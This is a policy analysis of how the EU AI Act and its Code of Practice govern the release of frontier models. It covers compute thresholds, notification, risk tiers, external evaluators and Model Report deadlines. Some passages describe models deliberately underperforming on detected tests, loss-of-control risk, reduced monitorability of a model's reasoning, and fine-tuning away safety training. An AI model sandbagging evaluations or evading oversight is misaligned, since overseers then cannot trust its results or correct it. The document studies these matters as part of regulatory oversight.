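For the 2027 model, a third of the training compute is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which few companies could afford. If the original developer keeps its figure secret and the modifier can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The test would then be almost four times stricter for the modifier.

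The Commission defends the relative test by arguing that a fixed compute threshold would treat modifiers of large and small models unequally, since retraining a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute. It also argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such an extensive modification will change the risks.

Compute is a poor guide to the risk of some modifications, though. A company can fine-tune a model to ignore its safety training with a tiny fraction of the original compute, and the result may be considerably more dangerous. The one-third rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that such a change significantly affects systemic risk. Another study in the same collection as Erben and colleagues' work proposes looking at changes in the model's behaviour instead. This would catch these cases, but such changes are much harder to measure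 than compute.

### The public list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets and intellectual property. The article sets no deadline for the first list and doesn't specify what each entry must contain.

The notification deadline helps explain the exception for trade secrets. In the 2027 example, the Commission would know about the model two weeks before training began, and publishing its name and size immediately would reveal an unreleased product to competitors. If the Commission waited until launch, outsiders could still see which models the rules cover, but they couldn't use the list to learn about models before release.

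### Does compute still pick out the right models?

Erben and colleagues point out advantages of using compute as the trigger. Developers can estimate it before training, it correlates with capabilities, and it rises with cost, so the rule falls mostly on companies with a lot of money. They judge that the other available measures do worse on these counts.

An earlier paper with the same main title, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommends that regulators use compute to find models that deserve oversight and further scrutiny. The results of that scrutiny can then inform which safeguards are appropriate. The Act's notification requirement fits this advice, but the Act goes further by using the same threshold to trigger duties to evaluate the model and reduce its risks.

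Critics question how much the Act relies on a single compute threshold. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects that one-dimensional thresholds depart from the technology-neutral approach of the rest of the Act. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that when lawmakers drafted the Act, pre-training took 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, so more pre-training reliably meant a better model. Developers now get much of their improvement from distillation, synthetic data, reward models and training in reasoning. The Commission's guidelines partly answer this criticism by counting the compute used for private synthetic data and later training, but they leave out parent models and reward models.

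The number of models is also a problem. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have crossed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, a far more manageable number for an office with 40 safety staff. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, concludes from its own projections that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

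However, evidence from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, suggests that raising the compute threshold would be risky. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, relays a clarification that the figure includes training after pre-training, which makes it roughly comparable with the EU's cumulative count.

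The presumption would have missed most of these models if the Commission had raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, or if the Act had kept the threshold in the draft of 28 November 2023.

According to Kaplan, public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. The Commission would have to rely partly on outside estimates to identify a model for designation if its provider had failed to notify. If these estimates are often wrong, officials may suspect companies whose models are below the compute threshold, and a company whose model is above it can more plausibly claim the estimate is wrong.

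Kaplan also writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many models and tests on a common scale and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer can match last year's model with about a sixth of the compute.

If that rate held for three years, a developer at the end of 2026 could match the capability of a 10^25 FLOP model from the end of 2023 with 10^25 / 6^3, or about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below even the Commission's rule of thumb for a general-purpose model. This extrapolation is crude, but the fixed threshold would quickly stop being a useful measure of capability even if the rate were somewhat different.

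The compute threshold still identifies frontier models tolerably well, because high-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models, and a copy of a 2023 model is no longer near the best. It is less suited to identifying dangerous models, because danger isn't relative in the same way. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer could reproduce a 10^26 FLOP model with 10^25 FLOP after about 15 months. If the original could help an amateur build a weapon, so could the copy, but the copy's developer might not have to notify the Commission.

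The Act's preamble calls the 10^25 threshold "initial", and Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend it, or add benchmarks and indicators, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission decides when a change is necessary and makes it by delegated act. Parliament and the Council have at least three months to object before the act takes effect.

The July 2026 amendments did not change the threshold. The guidelines also appear unchanged, since the page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offered only the July 2025 version in May 2026. The Commission has changed its own figures before. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) records that the consultation draft proposed 10^22 FLOP as the threshold for classifying a model as general-purpose, a tenth of the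 final figure.

Some developers are considering a different measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that labs track pretraining loss, which measures how well a newly pre-trained model predicts text. Each lab would adopt limits based partly on loss and commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss also doesn't capture what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Still, Pachocki's limit would require a developer to stop, while the EU threshold requires it to notify the Commission by email.

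### Notification and the three tests

Notification is not a precondition for release. Article 52 has no wording like the rule that non-EU providers must appoint an EU representative before release. A provider that launches without notifying risks a fine, but no provision makes the launch itself unlawful for that reason.

The notification requirement also doesn't impose a waiting period before release. A provider that has met its other duties can send the notification and release the model later the same day. A pending rebuttal doesn't delay the release either.

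Under Article 52, the Commission can reject a provider's rebuttal or designate a model as having systemic risk. Either decision confirms or adds to the provider's duties, but neither forbids a release. Any power to stop a release has to come from elsewhere in the Act.

Notification gives the AI Office time to use whatever other powers it has, but the amount of time varies a lot. The Office gets more than two months for the 2027 model, but may get none for the smaller model that unexpectedly crosses the threshold through extra reinforcement learning. If the smaller model's training compute passes 10^25 floating-point operations on 1 June and the developer only discovers this that day, it can launch on 8 June and notify on 15 June, provided it can show that it notified without delay.

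## July 2025: the Code's rules on when a provider may release

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it sets no deadline for the assessment and does not define acceptable risk. The Code's Safety and Security chapter fills both gaps for signatories. They must complete a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market and may release it only if they conclude that the risks are acceptable, which is the closest any rule for these models comes to a release gate.

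### Who wrote the Code and what signing brings

In autumn 2024 the European Commission appointed independent experts to lead four working groups, three of which produced the Safety and Security chapter. The chairs of those three were the AI researchers Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. The Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* appeared in November 2024 and the final text in July 2025. More than 1,400 companies, researchers, civil society groups and others gave input, according to Henry Papadatos's *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Papadatos commented on the drafts himself.

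The chapter became shorter and more general during drafting. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for systemic-risk models, and the final chapter has 10. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a law firm's summary, says the drafters cut detail on what companies should put in their risk frameworks and relied more on general principles.

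In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs admitted to "difficult trade-offs" but called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. They wrote it assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it.

Under the Commission's guidelines, as PYMNTS reported, following the Code does not create a presumption of compliance with the Act. The chapter also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Papadatos and CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, both wrote that following the Code would create such a presumption.

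The Code gives signatories a way to show compliance, which the Commission accepted in an opinion of 1 August 2025, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. A company that opts out of a chapter loses this advantage for the duties the chapter covers, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission also promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith.

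The Commission fines companies for breaching the Act, not the Code, so a signatory that broke the Code's release rule could still argue that it had met Article 55 in some other way. That argument would be hard to make for a company that had chosen the Code as its way of complying.

### The assessment before release

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, divide the full assessment (Measure 1.2) into four steps:

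1. Identify the systemic risks of the model.
2. Analyse each of them.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they are not, add safeguards and start again from the first step.

A signatory must complete this process at least once before placing the model on the market. It also runs lighter tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points it chooses, such as a certain amount of training compute.

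In the first step, every signatory must consider four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

The company must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm. Papadatos found that in July 2025 no company's framework fully covered even the four compulsory risks. Anthropic's did not address manipulation, and Meta's did not address loss of control.

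The analysis combines tests of the model with outside information, such as incident records and expert interviews, and ends in an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability range or a single word such as "moderate".

Much of the guidance on testing aims to stop companies from underestimating a model. Testers must try to bring out its full abilities at least as skillfully as the people who might misuse it would, and guard against the model deliberately doing badly because it has detected the test. They need enough time and suitable access, which may include a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods, so a careful assessment will usually take about a month, although a company can do much of it while still finishing the model.

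If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines its earlier conclusion, it must repeat the full assessment before making the change available, although it can reuse the parts that still hold. The rule can therefore cover upgrades that the Commission does not count as new models.

### Risk tiers, acceptance criteria and safety margins

The third step falls under Commitment 4, which requires each signatory to write down in its Framework how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, it must use risk tiers, which are levels of risk described mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model has not yet reached. For other risks, the signatory can use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

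A company might, for example, set these tiers for cyberattacks:

| Tier | What the model can do | Safeguards the company requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find known kinds of flaws in small programs | Ordinary usage rules |
| 2 | Help a novice break into a poorly defended network | Filters on requests, and checks on suspicious accounts |
| 3 | Break into a well-defended network without human help | Access for vetted customers only |

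A company can still release a model that reaches tier 2 if the safeguards for that tier are in place and work well enough. The tiers determine what the company must do before release, and they bar release only when it has no adequate safeguards. If a model reaches tier 3, the company must define a fourth tier, so that there is always a higher tier the model has not reached.

The company must also explain how it uses the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and justify why this ensures that both are acceptable. A company that only defined a tier and declared everything below it acceptable would not meet this requirement.

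The safety margin allows for error. It must take account of:

- changes in the model, such as abilities that improve after the assessment
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do
- safeguards that users may bypass or switch off.

Suppose tier 2 begins when a model completes half of a set of hacking tasks, and a company's model completes 42 percent. If the company thinks a skilled attacker could get the model to complete 52 percent, it should already apply the tier 2 safeguards. The Code sets no minimum safety margin and requires only that the margin be appropriate for the risk.

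The industry already used tiers of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares the Code's requirements with published frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. But CSET noted that, according to recent assessments of leading developers, almost none had defined acceptable risk thresholds. Having to justify a threshold in writing was therefore a bigger change than having to use tiers.

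### When the risk is not acceptable

Under Measure 4.2, signatories "will only proceed" with developing a model, making it available on the market or using it if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Read literally, the measure could require a company to stop training a model as well as to hold back its launch.

If the risks are not acceptable, or the company can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be, it must make them acceptable before proceeding. It can hold the model back, restrict it through licences or usage rules, or withdraw or recall a model already on the market, "as necessary". It must also add safeguards, then repeat the risk identification, the analysis and the decision on whether the risks are acceptable.

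A company therefore rarely has to choose simply between releasing a model and withholding it. The safeguards that Samwald and colleagues list include filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and opening access in stages. A company worried about biological weapons could give the model to vetted laboratories first and to the public some months later, once it has seen how people use it.

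Before releasing a model for download, which it can't undo, the company also has to consider how easily users could remove the safeguards by retraining the model. The Code's suggestions include withholding the parameters from download at first, a fairly strong measure for a company whose business depends on open models.

The Code doesn't limit the number of rounds or how long they may last. In principle, a model whose risks never become acceptable can never go on the market, but the company itself decides when the risks are acceptable and the process ends, and it doesn't need anyone else's agreement.

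### Who decides inside the company

The signatory writes the criteria, carries out the assessment and applies the criteria to the result. The AI Office receives the documentation but approves neither the criteria nor the decision to release. One measure meant to compensate for this is Commitment 8, which divides responsibility for systemic risk among people with different interests in the launch.

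| Responsibility | Task | Who can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Oversee how the company manages systemic risk | A committee of the supervisory board, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Help with risk management and check it, including through risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
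| Assurance | Tell the board or an independent body whether the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

A company that follows this arrangement is presumed to meet the measure on responsibilities, but it may choose a different arrangement. Smaller companies can use a simpler version.

It makes sense for the head of research or product to manage the risks, because that person can change the model. The same person usually has the most to gain from an early launch, which is why the Code requires the executive who monitors the risks to have no such role. However, Commitment 8 does not specify who makes the final decision to release, or give the chief risk officer a veto. A chief executive could launch over the risk officer's objections, provided the company had formally found the risks acceptable. The company would have to describe in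 its Model Report how it reached the decision.

Signatories must also give the responsible people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. One sign of this culture is that the company doesn't retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks. This protection could matter more than how the company assigns responsibility, since an employee who saw the test results may be the only person able to tell the AI Office that a finding of acceptable risk was wrong.

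The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, dated 28 October 2026, examines how to interpret Commitment 8. It concentrates on the measure that defines the four responsibilities, which it finds most in need of clarification. It interprets the wording in light of its context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives companies a detailed checklist. The first signatories had to divide up these responsibilities without the study, which came out more than a year after the Code and almost three months after the Commission gained the power to fine providers.

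### When outsiders must test the model

A company that tests its own model may not look hard for reasons to delay its release. The Code therefore requires that independent external evaluators also test the model as part of the full assessment, unless one of two exceptions applies.

The first exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one with regard to the risk in question. The existing model must itself count as safe, and the company must know enough about it to make the comparison. The new model must meet three conditions:

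- the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm
- it scores no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially increase the risk
- the company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

A cheaper, weaker version of a company's best model could easily qualify, but a model that advances the frontier usually couldn't, because its scores would be higher. A model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as the safe reference even if no outsider tested it, as long as the company has no reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

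The second exception applies when a company can't find qualified evaluators despite starting its search early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days. During the drafting, the think tank interface had proposed a very similar rule that required outside assessment by default and exempted companies only after a failed four-week search. A company that uses this exception can still release the model, but it must treat the missing evaluation as an additional source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

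External evaluators can't block a release either. The company must give them suitable access, information and time, and explain in its Model Report whether and how their findings influenced its decision, but it does not have to follow their advice. They mainly make a doubtful conclusion harder to defend, because the AI Office can compare the company's conclusions with the evaluators'.

That only works if the evaluators are competent and independent. The Code requires significant expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security. "Independent" means having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaching conclusions free from its control. Financial independence is hard to judge when the developer pays for the evaluation. A firm that gets nine-tenths of its income from one developer is more dependent than one that gets a tenth,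 but the Code gives no cut-off.

At an online workshop on 15 July 2026, the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. According to the page for the workshop report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, participants gave positive feedback but also raised questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office published the report on 21 October 2026 and describes it as its current view, which may change as the field develops. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office also asked for expert input on embedded evaluations of systemic-risk models.

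### When the Framework is due

A signatory must confirm its Framework, which means obtaining the approvals its internal procedures require, no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before placing that model on the market. It must give the AI Office access to an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it.

The developer in the earlier example, which notifies the Commission on 15 February 2027 and starts training on 1 March, would have to confirm its Framework by 15 March and send it by 22 March, when pre-training still has more than five weeks to run. The developer must therefore say what risks it will accept before it has test results for the finished model or customers waiting for it.

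The two-week deadline matters more for a developer that crosses the compute threshold unexpectedly. The Act's notification rule wouldn't prevent it from crossing on 1 June and launching on 8 June. But if it has signed the Code and has no Framework, it can't launch until at least two weeks after it confirms one. If it confirmed one on 1 June, it could launch on 15 June at the earliest. The AI Office might receive the Framework only on 8 June, a week before the launch.

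This delays release but falls short of a standstill. The company must wait until a certain date, but it doesn't need an answer from the AI Office, and the Code gives the Office no right to object in the meantime. Companies that already have a Framework face no delay, because the document covers all their models.

Signatories must review the Framework at least every 12 months after placing a model on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. They can update it at other times too. For each update, they must record what changed and why, and give the AI Office the updated Framework within five business days of its confirmation.

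### How far a self-judged rule constrains a company

CSET accepts that providers choose their own level of acceptable risk but argues that the rule still constrains them. Its main reason is that providers must set the criteria in advance, so they can't adjust their tolerance just before deciding on a release. Papadatos makes the same argument about risk tiers, which require companies to decide beforehand which capabilities would be unacceptable, rather than use their discretion around the time of deployment.

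It's much easier for a company to promise in March not to release a model that can do a certain thing than to refuse in June, when the model exists and a competitor has just launched. A company that breaks its own written criterion also leaves good evidence against itself, because the Commission would only have to prove that the company broke it, not how much risk is too much.

This argument is weakened, however, by companies' ability to update their Frameworks. The Code sets no minimum interval between an update and a release. A company whose model fails a criterion in June could perhaps loosen the criterion, record its reasons and launch the following week. The AI Office might object that the Framework for a release must be the one in force two weeks before it, or that the new criterion doesn't ensure acceptable risk. Both objections would be reasonable, but the Code's text doesn't settle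 whether either is correct.

Critics are more concerned with who sets the criteria. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, objects that the Code asks providers to justify their conduct and the criteria they set themselves, but lets them decide how much justification is enough. Lena argues that many of these decisions are value judgements that companies present as technical ones.

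One of her examples is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The company reported that it had become harder to monitor the model by reading its reasoning, but released it anyway, treating its underlying alignment, roughly its tendency to behave as intended, as the main safeguard. OpenAI added that it would not accept any further loss of monitorability. That may have been the right decision, but the company chose both the limit and when to apply it, and Martino Lena doubts that better science alone could settle such questions.

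Another of her examples shows a company using its discretion cautiously. When Astra refused a dangerous request during a test of its abilities, OpenAI assumed the model could have done the task and counted the refusal as a success. This may have made the model look more dangerous than it was. She objects that nothing obliged OpenAI to make this choice or identify it as a value judgement, so safety depended on the company's good faith.

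Papadatos shares some of these worries, although he calls the Code a massive step in the right direction. Companies can still decide what counts as an acceptable risk, and he would like future rules to set explicit limits. He points to aviation, where the US regulator accepts less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours. Regulators can set that limit because they know a lot about how aircraft fail. Nobody has comparable data on how language models might contribute to a biological attack, so a precise limit set today would be largely guesswork.

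Martino Lena's own proposal is more modest. The AI Office would keep a public list of the points in a model's lifecycle where companies must make value judgements, and require them to explain their choice at each one. It could then compare companies and question the outliers without having to set a limit itself. This would make lax criteria easier to spot, but a company could still release a model under them.

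The Code's rule is therefore likely to hold back a company that has set itself a clear limit and takes it seriously, or that expects somebody to check. It will do little to stop one that sets a generous limit and writes a plausible justification, unless officials read and challenge it. Papadatos doubts that fines alone will deter companies that already spend far more than they earn, and thinks success depends largely on how much political will and money the Commission puts into enforcement. In July 2025 the chairs called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit. A year later, fewer than half that many people were working on AI safety there.

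## July 2025: the Model Report and other documents due before release

Officials need to see a company's reasoning before they can challenge its finding that a model is safe enough to release. The Act alone doesn't guarantee this, because it requires providers to keep technical documentation but to give it to the AI Office only on request. The Code also requires signatories to send the AI Office a Model Report without being asked, normally by the day of release.

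### What the Act requires of every provider

*Article 53*, as published by the European Commission, requires a provider to write technical documentation for its model, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. National authorities may need it too, for instance to check a high-risk product built on the model. According to the Commission, they can ask the AI Office to request it for them.

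The *Annex XI* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the minimum contents. Every provider must describe the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, release date and licence, how the model was trained, the reasons for the main design choices, where the data came from, and how much compute and energy training used. The provider of a systemic-risk model must also describe its evaluation methods and results, its adversarial testing, and how the software components fit together.

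An official could learn a lot from such a file, but the annex doesn't require the provider to explain why it considers the model safe enough to release. So a provider could fill in every item truthfully for a model its own staff thought too dangerous to release.

Article 53 also sets no deadline for completing the documentation. Since a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market, the natural reading is that the documentation must be ready at release. No one is required to review it then, and the AI Office may never ask for it.

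If a company modifies someone else's model heavily enough to become a provider, the Commission expects the company to document only its changes and the new training data.

The Code splits these duties between two chapters. The Transparency chapter, reproduced in the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), covers the part of Annex XI that applies to all providers and includes a standard form. Measure 10.1 of the Safety and Security chapter covers the part for systemic-risk models. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must send Model Reports to the AI Office, but the European Commission notes that it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

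Under Measure 10.1, signatories keep detailed descriptions of the model for at least ten years after release, covering its architecture, evaluations and safeguards, and how it fits into AI systems. They also track their main risk management decisions, but needn't compile a record of them until the AI Office asks for it.

### What goes into a Model Report

Commitment 7 of the chapter by Samwald and colleagues has seven measures. The first five cover the Model Report's contents, and the last two cover updates and delivery.

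The report opens with a description of the model (Measure 7.1), including its capabilities and tendencies, how the company trained it, how it differs from the company's other models, and which versions will be on the market. The company also describes how people use or will use the model, including any use in building, supervising or testing other models. It must specify how it intends the model to behave: the principles the model should follow, which instructions take priority, and which topics it should refuse. The report must also include the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything.

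The next part, the reasons for proceeding (Measure 7.2), is the core of the report. The company must explain in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, including its safety margins. It must also describe how it made the decision and whether anyone outside the company, such as external evaluators, influenced it.

It must also list the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its justification. Suppose the 2027 developer finds that its model could help a novice break into a company network, but decides that the risk is acceptable because filters block nearly all such requests. It might write that the justification fails if somebody publishes a reliable way around the filters. If that happens in November, the developer would struggle to argue that nothing important has changed.

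Measure 7.3 requires the company to describe how it identified the risks, what it assumed about the model's use, and how likely and severe it thinks each harm is. The company must also compare the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. It must report all evaluation results that bear on systemic risk, along with the tasks, the scoring method and, where relevant, human performance on the same tasks.

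The company must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. These samples are an easy and rather good way to check what a score means. A score of 42 percent on a set of hacking tasks could mean that the model can't do the other 58 percent, that it refused them, or that the test software kept crashing. An official may be able to tell which by reading a few transcripts, though five samples won't reveal a rare problem.

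The same measure covers safeguards and their limitations, protection against theft, and the time and access that testers had. External evaluators can send their part of this information directly to the AI Office. The company also outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and how future models may differ from today's.

Under Measure 7.4, if outsiders tested the model or reviewed its security, the company must include their available reports, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain why it chose those evaluators. It doesn't have to endorse the reports. If no outsider tested the model, the company must show that one of the Code's exceptions applied.

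Measure 7.5 requires the company to tell the AI Office about anything in its work that materially changes the risks the Code is meant to control. The Code's examples include a much more efficient architecture, a method that makes it easier to train models across scattered data centres, and a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to read, which would weaken any safeguard that depends on reading it. Officials could also use this information when they assess other developers' models, since rivals often find the same techniques within months.

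### When the report is due

Under Measure 7.7, signatories must give the AI Office access to the report "by the time they place a model on the market", through either a secure channel or a public link. The AI Office gets the full text, except for redactions that national security law requires the company to make. For example, a developer that worked with its own government to test its model's knowledge of nuclear weapons might have to leave out some results.

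A company that sends the report at nine in the morning and opens access to the model at ten has met the deadline.

The report can also arrive up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory sends an interim report "without delay". The interim report must include the reasons for proceeding and the changes to the risk landscape, but it can omit the model description, the record of the evidence and the external reports. Officials may therefore have the company's argument for three weeks after the launch without most of the material they need to check it.

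It is unclear whether signatories using this exception must finish the report before release. Commitment 7 requires them to create the report before placing the model on the market, and Measure 7.7 only lets them delay providing it. Read strictly, these provisions require a finished report by release day. But there would be little point in allowing three weeks to deliver a finished document, so companies will probably use the time to finish writing.

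It's also unclear when the AI Office decides whether a company is acting in good faith. If it announced its doubts before a launch, the company would have to complete the full report by release day. The AI Office could delay the release slightly this way, but only until the company finished its paperwork.

### How the deadline moved during drafting

According to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*, the first draft of the Code already contained a forerunner of the Model Report, called the Safety and Security Report. Developers objected that having to submit it might imply that they needed approval. In response, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) clarified that the report was due at release, "not before", but encouraged companies to send it two weeks earlier.

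The European Commission published the third draft in March 2025. Its commitments required a report for each model but set no deadline, because the detailed measures were in separate documents. The final Code drops the suggestion to send the report two weeks before release and instead allows it to arrive up to three weeks after release.

The second draft also dropped a rule that the report had to match what the company used internally when it decided to release the model. Some respondents had called the rule onerous and warned that it would damage internal decision-making. The drafters gave the example of a legal department that might insist on strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. They replaced the rule with a duty to include the reasoning that justifies the release decision, and the final Code doesn't restore the original rule.

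### Updates after release

A signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for release (Measure 7.6). These grounds can include a serious incident or near miss, a condition listed in the report coming true, a material change in the model's abilities or in how people use it, or new testing methods showing that the original assessment was badly wrong.

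Each of these updates requires a new full risk assessment. The company should finish within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds for the update, but the Code doesn't define that period.

If the company's own changes to the model undermine the justification, for instance through further training, more tools or more computing power for each answer, the company must finish both the assessment and the updated report before users get the new version. A small correction to the model's tone wouldn't normally undermine the justification.

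But the AI Office may still receive the updated report after users get the changed model, because the company has five business days to send the report after confirming it. Suppose the 2027 developer wants to let its model operate other people's software from Wednesday 1 December. Under the rules, it can confirm the updated report on Tuesday 30 November, release the change the next day and send the report on 7 December. The company can also use the three-week delay for updates if it sends an interim report.

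Companies must also send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model hasn't changed since the last report, if they will release a more capable one in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one for every risk. Each update includes a version number and a list of what changed and why.

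### The 2027 release

Suppose the 2027 developer has signed the Code, releases its model on Wednesday 1 September, and meets each deadline on the last possible day.

| Document | Latest date the AI Office receives it | Time to read it before release |
|---|---|---|
| Notification, with the compute estimate | 15 February 2027 | 198 days |
| Framework | 22 March 2027 | 163 days |
| Technical documentation | No fixed date, only on request | None guaranteed |
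| Model Report, if on time | 1 September 2027 | 0 days |
| Interim Model Report, if the full one is late | 1 September 2027 | 0 days |
| Full Model Report, if late | 22 September 2027 | None (arrives 21 days after release) |
| First six-monthly update | 1 March 2028 | None (arrives six months after release) |

The date for the interim report assumes that "without delay" means by the time the full report was due.

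Before release, the AI Office has more than five months to read about the developer's general method, but potentially no time to read the model's test results. It could study the Framework and assess whether the acceptance criteria make sense, but it can't check whether the finished model meets them unless it asks for information or the developer shares results early.

The developer's schedule makes early sharing difficult. If external evaluators start on Monday 2 August and take the 20 business days that the Code considers appropriate for most tests, they finish on Friday 27 August. That leaves the developer two working days to consider their findings, decide whether the risks are acceptable and finish the report. To give the AI Office two weeks with the complete results, the developer would have to start testing earlier or launch later.

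The AI Office may learn more through informal cooperation. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) encourage providers to cooperate closely with the office during training, especially on systemic-risk models. The stated purpose is to help providers comply and to ensure "timely market placement". A developer that voluntarily shares draft results in July could get useful objections before the launch.

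### Reliefs for smaller firms and similar models

Small and medium-sized companies, and those in the next size class up, can include less detail in the Model Report to the extent that their size and capacity require. They still have to submit it by the same deadline, and they can ask the AI Office for help arranging external evaluations. Allowing less detail carries some risk, because a model's danger doesn't depend on how many people its developer employs. A firm with 60 staff might reasonably describe its governance more briefly, but thinner evidence on biological risk would be harder to defend.

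The relief for similar models makes more sense from a safety point of view. A model that is similarly safe to an existing one, or safer, doesn't need external evaluation. If that holds for every risk, it doesn't need six-monthly updates either. The company must still write a Model Report explaining how the model meets the conditions for comparison. It may cover several models in a single report if it can't sensibly explain its assessment of one without the others.

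A model released after the Code was published can serve as the safe reference model only once the AI Office has received its Model Report. A company that plans a series of smaller models based on its new flagship therefore has a reason to file the flagship's report promptly. If the reference model later turns out not to be safe enough, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

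Six months is a long time to keep relying on the comparison. Suppose researchers discover in October that the reference model can help with a cyberattack in a way nobody had tested for. The company could still use the comparison in place of the smaller model's missing tests until April, unless it had reasonable grounds to believe the discovery also undermined its justification for the smaller model. In that case, it would have to reassess within a reasonable time.

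### What the public gets to see

Signatories send the unredacted Model Report to the AI Office, which must treat it as confidential. Under Measure 10.2, they publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary describes the assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. Signatories can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would make their safeguards less effective, such as the exact rules of a filter. They don't have to publish a summary if the model is similarly safe to an existing one, or safer.

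The Code sets no deadline for the summary and doesn't specify who decides whether publication is necessary. In practice, the company decides first, and the AI Office would have to disagree with that decision.

The second draft was much firmer. Under it, companies would at least have published their Model Reports or something similar, such as the system cards that many developers already release with new models. A suggested target was within five days of release. Providers had complained that publishing the reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. The drafters first allowed more redactions, and by the third draft had limited publication to what was necessary.

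This makes the AI Office nearly the only reader of the full evidence. Outside researchers can compare a summary with their own tests of the released model, which may expose a badly wrong claim, but they can't check whether the company left an unfavorable result out of the summary. The office has few safety staff, so outside review of the full evidence would have helped it.

### Providers that have not signed

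A company that hasn't adopted the Code isn't required to submit a Model Report. Instead, *Article 55* requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The article sets no deadline for this and doesn't require the company to wait for the Commission's assessment before releasing its model.

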